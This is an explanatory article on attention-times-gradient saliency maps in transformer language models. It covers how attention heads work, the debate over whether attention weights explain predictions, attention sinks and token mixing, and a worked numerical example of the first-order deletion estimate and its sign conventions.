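# Attention-Times-Gradient Saliency Maps in Language Models: What They Measure, What They Show and Where They Mislead

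## What is an attention head, and what is a saliency map?

A saliency map shows how strongly each part of a neural network's input or internal workings influenced a particular output. Attention-times-gradient maps are saliency maps for the transformer, the architecture behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. They score the links that carry information from one word to another. These links belong to components called attention heads.

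Take a short prompt about film reviews, with slashes for line breaks:

> Review: a joy to watch / Sentiment: Positive / Review: dull and far too long / Sentiment: Negative / Review: I loved every minute / Sentiment:

The prompt contains two worked examples, each a review with its answer, and then a third review with the answer missing. A capable language model continues with "Positive". It does this without first being trained on the task and without any change to its parameters, the numbers that training sets. Performing a task from examples in the prompt alone is called in-context learning. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, tested it at scale with OpenAI's GPT-3, typically giving the model between 10 and 100 worked examples and one unfinished item. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, prefer a broader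 sense of the term, in which a model's predictions improve as it gets further into a text. Research on label words uses the narrower sense.

A label word is the token that states the answer in a worked example, here "Positive" and "Negative". The test input is the new item, "I loved every minute". The final token is the last colon, which has almost no meaning of its own, but the model produces its answer at that position.

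A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed list. If every word and every colon above is one token and line breaks don't count, the prompt has 27 tokens, with "Positive" at position 9, "Negative" at 19, "loved" at 23 and the final token at 27.

### From tokens to layers

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the first transformer, a translation model. Its encoder processed the original sentence, and its decoder produced the translation. GPT-3 and many later language models have no separate encoder, so researchers call them decoder-only.

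Such a model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the token and, in many designs, its place in the sequence. The vectors then go through a stack of layers. The largest version of GPT-3 has 96 layers and uses vectors with 12,288 entries. Each layer has two parts, attention and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which is a small, ordinary neural network. Each part computes something from the vectors and adds the result back to them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total at each position the residual stream, and treats it as a communication channel because later layers can use whatever earlier layers add.

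The MLP processes each position separately, so only attention moves content between positions. If the word "loved" affects the prediction at the final colon, its content must reach the colon through attention, either directly or through other positions (for example, from "loved" to "minute" in one layer and from "minute" to the colon in a later one). Attention is therefore a natural place to look for the route that information took.

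### Inside a head

The attention part of a layer consists of several heads that run in parallel, 8 in the original transformer and 96 in the largest GPT-3. Each head multiplies the residual stream at every position by three learned matrices to get three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. The queries and keys determine how much of one position's value vector the head passes to another position.

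For the final token, at position 27, the head computes the dot product of the token's query with the key at every position. Each dot product multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, giving one score per position. The head then divides the scores by the square root of the number of entries in each vector. Vaswani and colleagues used vectors of 64 entries, so they divided by 8. Without the division, vectors with more entries produce larger scores, which they suspected would make the gradients in the next step extremely small.

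The next step is the softmax. It raises the number e to the power of each score and divides each result by the total, so that the outcome is a set of positive shares that sum to 1. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. These shares are the attention weights, and with them the head computes its output at position i:

o_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j

The head scales the value vector v_j of every position j by the attention weight A_ij and adds up the results to get o_i. It then multiplies o_i by one more matrix and adds the product to the residual stream at position i. The contributions of all heads in a layer sum, as Elhage and colleagues stress, so one can study each head separately.

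The weights of one head form a square grid called the attention matrix. Row i is the destination, the position that receives information, and column j is the source, the position that supplies it. The entry A_27,9 is the share of its attention that the final token gives to "Positive". Information flows from column to row, the reverse of the index order, which confuses people because papers word it differently. *Label Words are Anchors* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes entry (i, j) of its score matrix as the flow from word j to word i, while *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes A_ij as the weight from token i to token j. The two papers agree on the mechanism, but the first wording follows the direction of information and the second follows the direction of attention. A connection is one entry in an attention matrix, which links one source to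 one destination in one head of one layer.

"Query" is even more confusing. Inside a head, it means a vector that every position has, but in writing about prompts it often means the item to be answered. Wang and colleagues use the letter q for the final position and a bold q for the query vector, and one of their formulas contains a q with a q as its subscript. "Test input" is a safer name for the item, so that "query" refers only to the vector.

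Almost half of the grid is empty because a causal mask stops each position from reading later tokens. The model is trained to predict each next token, which would be trivial if it could read ahead. The mask sets the scores of all later positions to minus infinity before the softmax, so their weights are 0 and the permitted weights still sum to 1. In the film prompt, the label word "Positive" at position 9 can therefore take in information from "a joy to watch", but not from the second example or the test input, in any layer. Any comparison between the test input and the worked examples has to happen at later positions.

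Row 1 of the grid has one permitted entry and row 27 has 27, which makes 378 connections per head. The largest GPT-3 has 96 heads in each of 96 layers, or 9,216 heads, so a prompt of 21 words and six colons can produce as many as 3.5 million connections.

Some heads have a function that people can describe. For example, the induction heads that Olsson and colleagues studied find an earlier occurrence of the current token or tokens, attend to whatever came next, and make the model more likely to repeat it. In the film prompt, "Sentiment:" has occurred twice before, followed once by "Positive" and once by "Negative". An induction head at the final token would attend to both label words, but would not by itself determine which is right.

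Other heads put most of their weight on a token that contributes little content, called an attention sink. The weights in a row must sum to 1, so a head must place them somewhere even when no token is relevant, very often on the first token, here "Review". Su and colleagues report that in LLaMA and other widely used models, the first token frequently gets the largest weight in 98% of heads. According to *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026), its value vector is close to zero, so even a weight of 0.9 adds almost nothing to o_i. This small contribution may still matter. *Contribution Weights* (2026) found that the value vectors of sinks point systematically away from those of meaningful tokens, and that setting the sink's vector to zero in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model changed the direction of some heads' outputs.

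### Loss and gradient

After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream at the final token by one more matrix. This gives a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax then turns the logits into probabilities, such as 0.8 for "Positive".

The loss is a single number that measures how bad that prediction is, given the right answer. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, which for one token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. The loss is 0 at a probability of 1, 0.22 at 0.8, 0.69 at 0.5 and 2.30 at 0.1.

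The gradient of the loss with respect to any number inside the model is the rate at which the loss would change if that number rose very slightly and everything computed from it were updated. Suppose the gradient with respect to the attention weight A_27,9 is −0.4. Raising that weight by 0.01, with the other weights in the row held fixed, would lower the loss by about 0.004, so slightly more attention to "Positive" would favor the correct answer. If the gradient were +0.4, the same change would raise the loss by about 0.004. The estimate is good for small changes but can be poor for large ones, because the loss is a curved function of the weight.

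An algorithm called backpropagation starts at the loss and works backwards through the layers, computing the gradients for all the intermediate numbers in one pass. Training uses the gradients with respect to the parameters to adjust them. Saliency methods leave the parameters unchanged and use gradients with respect to other quantities.

### From pixels to connections

Saliency maps were originally made for images. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) ranks the pixels of a photograph by their influence on a classifier's score for one class, such as "dog". In a linear classifier, the score is a weighted sum of the pixels, so the size of each pixel's weight measures its influence. A deep network is far from linear, but a linear function approximates it close to a given image. The weights of that function are the gradients of the class score with respect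 to the pixels.

Their saliency map shows the absolute value of the gradient at each pixel, or for colour images the largest absolute value among the colour channels. The brightest pixels are those where a small change would move the score the most. Computing the map takes one backward pass, and nobody has to mark where the dog is. To test whether the maps located the objects, Simonyan and colleagues converted them into bounding boxes and entered the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge. Their error rate was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, which is respectable for a network trained on image labels without object locations.

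In a language model, tokens take the place of pixels. Each token enters as a vector, so its gradient is also a vector, and taking the gradient's length is a simple way to get a single score. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) applied a method of this family to the open model LLaMA-3.2 as it completed a description of a person. The method traced the prediction "liberal" to the word "Columbia" and the prediction "conservative" to the words "the South".

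A map of this sort for the film prompt has 27 scores. It may well show that "loved" mattered, but it cannot show whether its content went straight to the final token or through "minute", or whether the first worked example mattered for its review or only for its label. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write more generally that attribution to the input identifies what matters for a prediction, but not necessarily how the model uses it. They add that researchers can apply the same methods to a network's internal states.

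Wang and colleagues applied the saliency idea from Simonyan and colleagues to attention. They scored each entry of the attention matrix by multiplying the attention weight by the gradient of the loss with respect to it. This scores the connections between tokens rather than the tokens themselves. The map for one head is a 27-by-27 grid with its upper triangle blank, and the link from "Positive" to the final token has its own cell.

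Researchers could also change the model's internal states and watch the answer. In patching, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, lay it out, one runs the model on a first prompt and saves its internal states, then runs it on a similar second prompt while overwriting a chosen state with the saved one. The second film prompt might have "hated" in place of "loved". If copying a single head's output from the "loved" run is enough to turn the answer from "Negative" back to "Positive", that output carries information that separates the two reviews. Copying in the opposite direction, from the "hated" run into the "loved" run, tests whether the answer "Positive" depends on that output. (The "source" and "destination" of a patch are the two runs, and have nothing to do with the source and destination of a connection.)

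Patching gives direct evidence about causes, but each state tested requires another run. Testing 3.5 million connections individually would take 3.5 million runs, whereas gradients can score them all with one forward and one backward pass. Gradient scores take so little compute because they are extrapolated from a slope, without removing or replacing anything. They are meant to show only which connections mattered for a single prediction.

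## Why are attention weights alone a poor explanation?

A model computes attention weights as part of making a prediction, so reading them takes no extra computation. They are positive and sum to 1, and a heatmap of them looks like a picture of what mattered. By 2019 many papers were presenting such heatmaps as explanations of a model's predictions. The dispute that followed is about faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what drives the output. A heatmap can look sensible to a reader without being faithful.

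### Different attention, same prediction

Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned in *Attention is not Explanation* that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing them should change the prediction.

They worked mainly with BiLSTMs, recurrent networks that read a text word by word in both directions and produce a vector for each word that reflects the word and its surroundings. A single attention layer takes a weighted average of these vectors, and a final layer turns the average into a prediction. Each text has one row of attention weights, whereas a transformer has thousands of matrices. The tasks included judging film reviews, sorting news articles, finding diagnoses in hospital discharge notes and answering questions.

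For each text, Jain and Wallace ranked the words by attention weight and again by the size of the output's gradient with respect to each word. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A τ of 0 means the rankings are unrelated, and 0.4 means they agree on 70% of pairs. The average τ ranged from 0.08 to 0.47, depending on the dataset and class. When they replaced the BiLSTM with a simple encoder that processes each word separately, the averages rose to between 0.48 and 0.84. They suspected that the BiLSTM caused the low agreement, because its vectors can contain information from any word in the text, while the heatmap assigns each weight to a single word.

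Jain and Wallace then changed the weights. One negative film review got a score of 0.01 with the attention concentrated on "waste". They found other weights that concentrated on "was" and still gave 0.01. Shuffling the review's weights at random changed the output by a median of 0.006. They also searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). They measured the difference with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical weights and cannot exceed 0.69. For many texts, the search found weights with a divergence close to that maximum.

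Notes from patients with diabetes were an exception, in that changing the attention did change the prediction, probably because a few words are enough to determine the diagnosis. Jain and Wallace also conceded that gradients are not a ground truth, that long texts with many irrelevant words may lower τ, and that the trained attention layer might be unlikely to produce the weights they had found.

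### Removing weights in order

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested a weaker claim: that attention weights rank the vectors entering the attention layer, rather than the original words, by importance. They set chosen weights to zero and rescaled the rest to sum to 1, which has the same effect as masking the chosen entries before the softmax. Their 24 models classified texts into five or ten classes. Sixteen had a recurrent or convolutional encoder below the attention layer, and eight had no encoder.

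Removing the largest attention weight usually changed the output more than removing a random one, which is weak evidence that the weights reflect importance. But in the recurrent models tested with attention over sentences, removing either one left the predicted class unchanged in 84 to 90% of texts.

So they removed weights one after another until the predicted class changed. With a good ranking, this should take few removals. They compared four orders: random, by attention weight, by the gradient of the predicted class's probability with respect to each weight, and by that gradient times the weight. Wang and colleagues later used almost the same score as the last one, but with the gradient of the loss instead of a class probability.

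In 10 of the 16 models with encoders, the gradient order needed fewer removals than the attention order for more than half of the texts. In all 16, it needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more. The product order often needed slightly fewer than the gradient order. In the models without encoders, the attention order did as well as the gradient order or better, and the product order still often needed the fewest removals.

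In their results for the first removal alone, removing the item that the product ranked first changed the predicted class more often than removing the item with the largest attention weight. This held in all 24 models. Removing the item that the gradient ranked first changed the class less often than removing the item with the largest weight in 14 of them. A large gradient on a tiny weight doesn't matter much when the experiment removes only that weight, and multiplying the gradient by the weight corrects for this.

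The test slightly favors gradients because it changes the attention weights, and the gradients are slopes with respect to those same weights. None of the orders produced short explanations. In models that attended over hundreds of words, even the better orders often required removing a large fraction of them.

### What the reply rescues

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but challenged the search for alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the layer that computes them and searched for alternatives separately for each text. An average IMDb review has 179 tokens, and the model reduces them to a single number, so it is unsurprising that many weightings produce the same number. Wiegreffe and Pinter also held that attention can be an explanation without being the only one.

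"Attention is not not Explanation" proposed four tests on BiLSTMs that choose between two classes. The first test gave every word equal attention weight. On one news dataset, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. On the diabetes notes, it fell from 0.775 to 0.706. Shuffling the weights of a model that barely needs its attention layer reveals little about attention in general, so the paper dropped the two news datasets.

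Next they trained eight models from different random starting points. On the notes of patients without diabetes, attention already varied a great deal between models, which makes the alternative weights found there less impressive. On single sentences from film reviews (the SST dataset), attention stayed fairly stable.

In the third test, they gave ready-made attention weights to a much simpler network that processes each word without its context. This network performed better with weights from a trained BiLSTM than with equal weights or weights it learned itself.

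For the fourth test they trained entire adversarial models to imitate the original's predictions while attending differently. This succeeded. The adversaries matched the original F1 scores with average divergences of 0.41 to 0.51, less extreme than what the text-by-text search had found but still large. As guides for the simple network, however, their weights were mostly bad:

| Weights given to the simple network | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
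|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the trained BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the adversarial model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

(F1 scores from Wiegreffe and Pinter.)

The tests support the claim that trained attention weights are not arbitrary, because a different network can use the information they carry about which words matter for the task. This does not establish that the weights show why a given model made a given prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter themselves built models that attend differently but make the same predictions, and they wrote that this should give pause to anyone who wants one faithful explanation. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) observes that both sides of the debate rely mainly on experiments and that neither has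 definitive theoretical support.

### What carries over to transformers

These early studies mostly used recurrent networks with one attention layer (two in Serrano and Smith's hierarchical models), and most of their tasks were classification. Their results don't directly apply to a model with dozens of layers that predicts the next token. Shuffling attention weights is especially unlikely to be harmless in a transformer, because only attention moves content between positions. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (Bastings and Filippova, 2020) cites work by Vashishth and colleagues in which random attention weights hardly hurt text classification, whereas equal weights badly damaged a translation model.

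The weak correlation also appears in transformers. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020) trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether a verb is singular or plural, then replaced the input words one at a time with a placeholder. The effect of each replacement correlated poorly with attention to that word, except in the first layer.

*Token-wise Decomposition of Autoregressive Language Model Hidden States for Analyzing Model Predictions* (Oh and Schuler, 2023) reports a similar result for OPT-125M, a small decoder-only language model. Oh and Schuler split the model's final vector into one part per input token, removed one token's part and measured how far the log probability of the next word fell. Across roughly 189 million token pairs from two text collections, this measure correlated only weakly with the attention weights in each layer, though the correlation was again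 strongest in the first.

The mismatch also has causes specific to transformers, some in the arithmetic of a single head and others in the stacking of layers.

### Different weights, same head output

A head's output o_i is the weighted sum of the value vectors. Suppose each value vector has a single entry, and three tokens have the values 1, 2 and 3. Attention weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 give an output of 2, and so do weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. The middle token has the highest weight in the first heatmap and the lowest in the second, but every later layer receives the same number.

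Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) proved in *On Identifiability in Transformers* that when an attention head reads a long enough text, infinitely many sets of weights give the same output. If value vectors have d entries and the head reads more than d + 1 tokens, weight can always be shifted among the tokens without changing the output or the sum of the weights. Softmax weights are never exactly 0, so a small enough shift also keeps them all positive. In BERT, a transformer that reads a text in both directions at once, d is 64, so the proof applies when a head reads more than 65 tokens. The 27-token film prompt would be too short, though a prompt with dozens of worked examples would be long enough.

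Brunner and colleagues propose subtracting the part of the attention weights that has no effect on the output, and they call the remainder effective attention. BERT's middle layers give large weights to a separator token that marks the end of a passage, but this peak disappears in the effective attention. Effective attention values can be negative, so they can't be read as shares of attention.

Two later papers dispute this argument. According to *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021), the proof leaves out how a head computes its weights from queries and keys, and whether the weights are unique depends heavily on the size of the key vectors. The head may be unable to produce some of the alternative weights. In *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, Naim and Asher (2024) call the formal arguments against attention weights incorrect. They propose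 their own version, "efficient attention", which they find to be both necessary and sufficient for the model's output on tasks that require context.

The objections have some merit, since anyone with access to a model can read the weights it used without inferring them from the output. But heatmaps are still hard to interpret, because part of the pattern in a long row may not affect anything the model computes afterwards, and a reader can't tell which part from the weights alone.

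### Large weights on small vectors

Each term in the formula for o_i is an attention weight times a value vector, but a heatmap of attention weights shows only the weight. A weight of 0.8 on a value vector of length 0.1 contributes a vector of length 0.08, while a weight of 0.1 on a value vector of length 3 contributes one of length 0.3, almost four times as long.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measured both factors in BERT on 992 passages from Wikipedia. They applied the head's output matrix to each value vector, multiplied the resulting vector by its attention weight and recorded the length. For the separator token, the attention weight and the vector's length before weighting had a rank correlation of −0.69, so the heads that attended to it most tended to get the shortest vectors from it. The correlation was −0.25 for commas and periods,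 and close to zero for ordinary words. Separators and punctuation get heavy attention in a heatmap of the weights, but the lengths of the weighted vectors show that these tokens contribute little to the heads' output.

BERT also plays down very common words this way. Rarer words had longer vectors (a rank correlation of 0.75), but the attention weights had almost no relation to word frequency (0.06).

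Kobayashi and colleagues then extracted word alignments from a German-to-English translation transformer and compared them with alignments made by people. When they matched each English word to the German word with the largest attention weight, the error rate in the best layer was 47.7%. Choosing by weighted vector length lowered it to 41.4%. When they matched German words to the English word the decoder had just read, rather than the one it was about to write, the error rate was 29.8% with attention weights and 25.0% with weighted vector length. These gains are moderate, and they come from a task that has right answers.

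A vector's length still doesn't show how much it affects the answer. A long vector may point in a direction that has no bearing on the answer, or another long vector may cancel it. Kobayashi and colleagues note the opposite problem with plain gradients, which measure how steeply the output changes with an input but leave out the input's size.

### Attention sinks

BERT's separator token behaves much like an attention sink, and a sink can take a very large share of the attention. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) reports measurements by Qiu and colleagues on a 15-billion-parameter model, in which the first token received 46.7% of the attention on average and 83% in one layer.

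*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that the first token's keys and values are much shorter than those of other tokens. The first token still gets high attention scores because its key points in much the same direction as the queries. This more than makes up for the key's short length, which reduces its dot product with each query.

Sinks seem to have a use. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that sinks keep a model from mixing its tokens too much, because a head that attends to the sink leaves the destination token nearly unchanged. The sink may also carry structured, global information that shapes the output, according to a recent analysis cited in *BOS Summary* (2026). Deleting the first column of every heatmap and trusting the rest would therefore be too simple.

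Readers can also mistake sinks for evidence. *From Senses to Decisions* (Suharitdamrong, Awais and colleagues, 2026) studied the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Omni, a model that answers questions about videos with sound. It tracked what the final token attends to as the model picks one of four answers. Through most of the network, the token attended mainly to text. At layer 31 its attention to the video jumped, and it stayed high until the end. A reader would naturally conclude that the model draws on the video again just before it answers.

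The jump came from a handful of video tokens, usually the first one in a frame. Their internal vectors were unusually large, with peaks in the same entries as those of the sinks in the text. Suharitdamrong and colleagues then masked the connections from layer 31 onward. Accuracy on their benchmark stayed at 42.24% when the final token could no longer attend to the video, and was 42.52% when no text token could attend to the video or the sound.

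They concluded that no audio-visual information flows through these late layers. Unchanged accuracy shows only that the model didn't need such flow for its answers, and accuracy is a coarse measure. But they also blocked connections in windows of seven layers throughout the network and measured the change in the answer's probability, which is more sensitive. Information from the video and sound passed into the question tokens in the middle layers, and from there to the final token in later layers. They found no direct flow from the video or sound to the final token, and the most conspicuous feature of the attention map was on a route that the model did not use.

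### Positions that no longer stand for their words

A heatmap labels its rows and columns with words, but a head attends to vectors, and beyond the first layer these vectors mix information from several words. In the film prompt, the vector at "minute" may contain a good deal of information from "loved" by layer 20, so a large weight on "minute" in that layer could mean that the head is using the information from "loved".

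Brunner and colleagues estimated how much BERT mixes information from different tokens at each position. For each position, they computed the gradient of its vector with respect to every input token and converted the gradients' lengths into shares of their total. The median share of a position's own token was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. In the last two layers, another token had the largest share at 30% of positions.

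The labels still carry information. Brunner and colleagues also trained a linear map to recover the original token from the vector, and it was right for 93% of tokens in the last layer. A position keeps the identity of its word even though most of the influence on it comes from elsewhere. The shares of influence are themselves gradient estimates, from a model that reads in both directions. In a decoder-only model, a position can mix only with earlier ones, so the first position doesn't mix with any other.

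Mixing matters in decoder-only models too. In *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023) traced predictions of GPT-2 and similar models back to the input, with and without a correction for mixing. The uncorrected version assumes that each position still represents its own token. They tested both versions on sentences where grammar determines which word matters, such as the noun that decides between "has" and "have". The corrected version did better when that word was far from the prediction.

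Multiplying by a gradient does not solve this problem. An attention-times-gradient score also belongs to a pair of positions, so a high score for the column "minute" does not show which words' information had reached that position.

### Why not use input saliency instead?

Bastings and Filippova ask why anyone would use attention as an explanation. Most papers in the dispute wanted to know which input words mattered for a prediction, and input saliency is designed to find that out. It accounts for the whole computation from input to output, while an attention weight reflects only one point in it, where the vectors may already mix information from different words. Saliency requires one additional backward pass and about one line of code. They also find it ironic that researchers judge attention by comparing it with gradients when they could have used the gradients in the first place.

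The argument is hard to rebut, but Bastings and Filippova make it only for that goal. They call the role of attention inside a model a perfectly justified subject of research, and they admit that a set of scores, one per word, explains a prediction only in a very narrow sense.

Researchers who study language models often also want to know the route that information takes through the model, which a single score per word cannot show. Attention matrices have a separate entry for each step of that route, but the size of the attention weight does not reliably measure how much the step mattered.

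Attention-times-gradient maps keep the attention weights but use the gradient to help measure how much each one affects the output. This partly answers Bastings and Filippova's objection. The gradient of the loss with respect to an attention weight reflects everything that happens between that connection and the output, including the size and direction of the value vector. It does not reflect how the source position gathered its content in earlier layers.

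## What does attention times gradient measure?

In one head, the attention-times-gradient score of the connection from source j to destination i is

s_ij = A_ij · ∂L/∂A_ij

where L is the loss. The score estimates how the loss would change after deletion of the connection, which means setting A_ij to zero and leaving the other weights in the row as they are.

### From a slope to a deletion

Deletion moves the weight from A_ij to 0, a step of −A_ij. If the loss were a straight line, the change would be its slope, the gradient, times the step:

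L(with A_ij = 0) − L ≈ −A_ij · ∂L/∂A_ij = −s_ij

Suppose the final token of the film prompt gives "Positive" an attention weight of 0.3, and the gradient of the loss with respect to that weight is −0.4. The score is −0.12, so setting the weight to zero should raise the loss by about 0.12. This estimate is a first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates the loss curve by its tangent. It follows from the definition of a gradient, so it holds for any network architecture.

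The estimate came to attention maps from pruning, the removal of parts of a trained network to make it smaller and faster. In *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016) wanted to know which feature maps could be removed from an image classifier with the least change in its loss. A feature map is a grid of numbers that records where in the image the network detected some pattern. The exact method is to remove each feature map separately and measure the loss again, but this is slow for VGG-16, a standard image network with 4,224 feature maps. So they estimated the change by multiplying each activation by its gradient, which training computes anyway. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) writes the rule for a single activation a as L(a = 0) ≈ L(a) − a · ∂L/∂a. Replacing a with an attention weight gives the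 formula above.

The tangent leaves out a remainder that depends on how sharply the loss curves and on the square of the step. Molchanov and colleagues dropped it mainly because it requires a lot of computation. They also noted that their networks used ReLU, a function made of two straight pieces, which tends to keep the curvature small. This second reason is weaker for a transformer, where a change in one layer goes through the softmaxes of every later layer.

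The gradient alone is not enough, because a steep slope on a tiny attention weight matters little, as Serrano and Smith showed by removing single weights. Bastings and Filippova say the gradient measures sensitivity, which is how much the output changes when an input changes. They distinguish this from saliency, which is the effect the input actually had on the prediction.

### Weight, content and use

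The gradient with respect to an attention weight has a simple form. The head's output at position i is o_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j. Let g_i be the gradient of the loss with respect to o_i, a vector of the same length as o_i.

Raising A_ij by a small amount ε adds ε v_j to o_i. It changes nothing else directly, because the attention weight enters the computation only there. The loss therefore changes by ε times the dot product of v_j and g_i, and so

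∂L/∂A_ij = v_j · g_i

*Gradient Dynamics of Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) derives this identity for a single head whose output goes through one matrix to the logits. It also holds in a deep model, because g_i accounts for everything after the head, including the head's output matrix, the later MLPs and any change in where later heads attend. The only difference is that calculating g_i takes more steps, which backpropagation carries out.

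Substituting the identity into the score gives

s_ij = A_ij (v_j · g_i)

The score is the product of the attention weight, the content of the value vector, and how the rest of the model uses that content. It is near zero if the weight is tiny, or if the value vector is very short or points in a direction that doesn't affect the loss. Kobayashi and colleagues' weighted vector length is also near zero in the first two cases, but not necessarily in the third, because it doesn't include g_i.

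The last factor also depends on the destination. Suppose the loss counts only the answer at the final token of the film prompt, position 27. In the last layer, a head's output at positions 1 to 26 can no longer reach position 27, so g_i is zero for those rows. Of the 378 connections in each head of that layer, 351 therefore score exactly 0, however large their attention weights are. In earlier layers, a connection into "Positive" at position 9 can have a large score, because later heads may carry the content at that position to the final token.

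### A worked example

The following example uses a model small enough to compute by hand. It has a single layer with one attention head, and no residual stream or MLP. The final token attends to three positions: a sink, a label word and a text word. The head's output has two entries, which are the logits for "Positive" (the correct label) and "Negative".

The weights are 0.70 for the sink, 0.20 for the label word and 0.10 for the text word. The value vectors are (0, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 1). The output is

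0.70 × (0, 0) + 0.20 × (3, 0) + 0.10 × (0, 1) = (0.6, 0.1)

The softmax turns these logits into probabilities of 0.6225 for "Positive" and 0.3775 for "Negative". The loss is −ln 0.6225, or 0.474.

Next comes g, the gradient at the output. For cross-entropy loss, the gradient at each logit is the predicted probability minus the desired one, which is 1 for the correct token and 0 for the others. Here that gives

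g = (0.6225 − 1, 0.3775 − 0) = (−0.3775, 0.3775)

Increasing the first logit lowers the loss, and increasing the second raises it at the same rate. The dot product of g with each value vector gives the gradient with respect to the corresponding attention weight: 0 for the sink, 3 × (−0.3775) = −1.133 for the label word and 0.378 for the text word. Multiplying each gradient by its attention weight gives scores of 0, −0.227 and +0.038.

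We can test them by deleting each connection in turn and recomputing the loss. Without the label word, the output is (0, 0.1) and the loss is 0.744. Without the text word, the output is (0.6, 0) and the loss is 0.437.

| Source | Attention weight | Score | Predicted change in loss | Actual change in loss | Probability of "Positive" after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sink | 0.70 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.622 |
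| Label word | 0.20 | −0.227 | +0.227 | +0.270 | 0.475 |
| Text word | 0.10 | +0.038 | −0.038 | −0.037 | 0.646 |

A heatmap of the attention weights would show mainly the sink. Its attention-times-gradient score is zero, which is correct because deleting it has no effect. Masking it would have an effect, because the other two weights would grow. The value vectors of real sinks are short but seldom exactly zero, so their scores may not be zero. The label word gets less than a third of the sink's attention, but without it the probability of "Positive" falls below one half and the model answers "Negative".

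A fourth token with the value vector (2, 2) would raise both logits equally and leave the probabilities unchanged. Its gradient is 2 × (−0.3775) + 2 × 0.3775 = 0, so its score is 0 at any weight. Weighted vector length, which leaves out g, would give it almost three times the text word's score at the same weight.

The score underestimates the effect of the label word by 16% and overestimates that of the text word by 3%. Nearly all of both errors comes from the curvature of the loss. In this model the loss depends only on the gap between the two logits, which is 0.5, and its second derivative with respect to that gap is 0.6225 × 0.3775 = 0.235. Deleting the label word narrows the gap by 0.6. The correction for curvature is half the second derivative times the square of that change, or 0.042, which raises the predicted effect from 0.227 to 0.269. The actual effect is 0.270. Deleting the text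 word widens the gap by only 0.1, so the correction is only 0.001. Because the correction grows with the square of the change in the gap, a change six times as large needs a correction 36 times as large, and the estimate is least reliable for the connections that matter most.

Both predicted changes are also lower than the actual ones, because cross-entropy loss curves upward as a function of the logits and so never falls below its tangent. This is guaranteed only because the head's output is itself the logits. In a deep model, the layers between the head and the logits can make the loss curve either way.

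### What the sign means

A negative score means that the connection lowered the loss and so supported the correct answer, while a positive score means that it raised the loss. Readers can easily get this backwards because they may expect helpful connections to have positive scores. The confusion comes from the minus sign in the deletion formula, which makes the predicted effect of removing a connection the opposite of its score. Agarwal and colleagues avoid it by treating the negative of the gradient as the marginal benefit of more attention.

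Whether a source counts as helpful depends on which token the loss treats as correct. If "Negative" were the right answer in the worked example, g would be (0.6225, −0.6225), and the scores would be 0, +0.373 and −0.062. The label word would then be the harmful source and the text word the helpful one, even though the model and its output are the same. The nonzero scores would also be larger in magnitude, because the model would be further from the right answer.

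Most published maps drop the sign. Simonyan and colleagues used absolute values for images, and Wang and colleagues did so for attention. *Reasoning Fails Where Step Flow Breaks* (Xu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) also drops the sign in its work on models that write out their reasoning, as do *METER* (2026), on causal reasoning, and *Combining Hierarchical Cognitive Process with Process Supervision for Interpretable Scene Safety Understanding* (2026), on models that rate how safe a scene is.

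With absolute values, the three scores in the example become 0, 0.227 and 0.038. The text word's effect now looks like a weaker version of the label word's, although it pushed the prediction the other way. In the film prompt, the cells for "Positive" and "Negative" in the final token's row might be equally bright, and an unsigned map could not show whether both supported the answer or one opposed it. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) left Simonyan and colleagues' maps out of its comparison because the absolute value hides whether a feature counts for or against the output.

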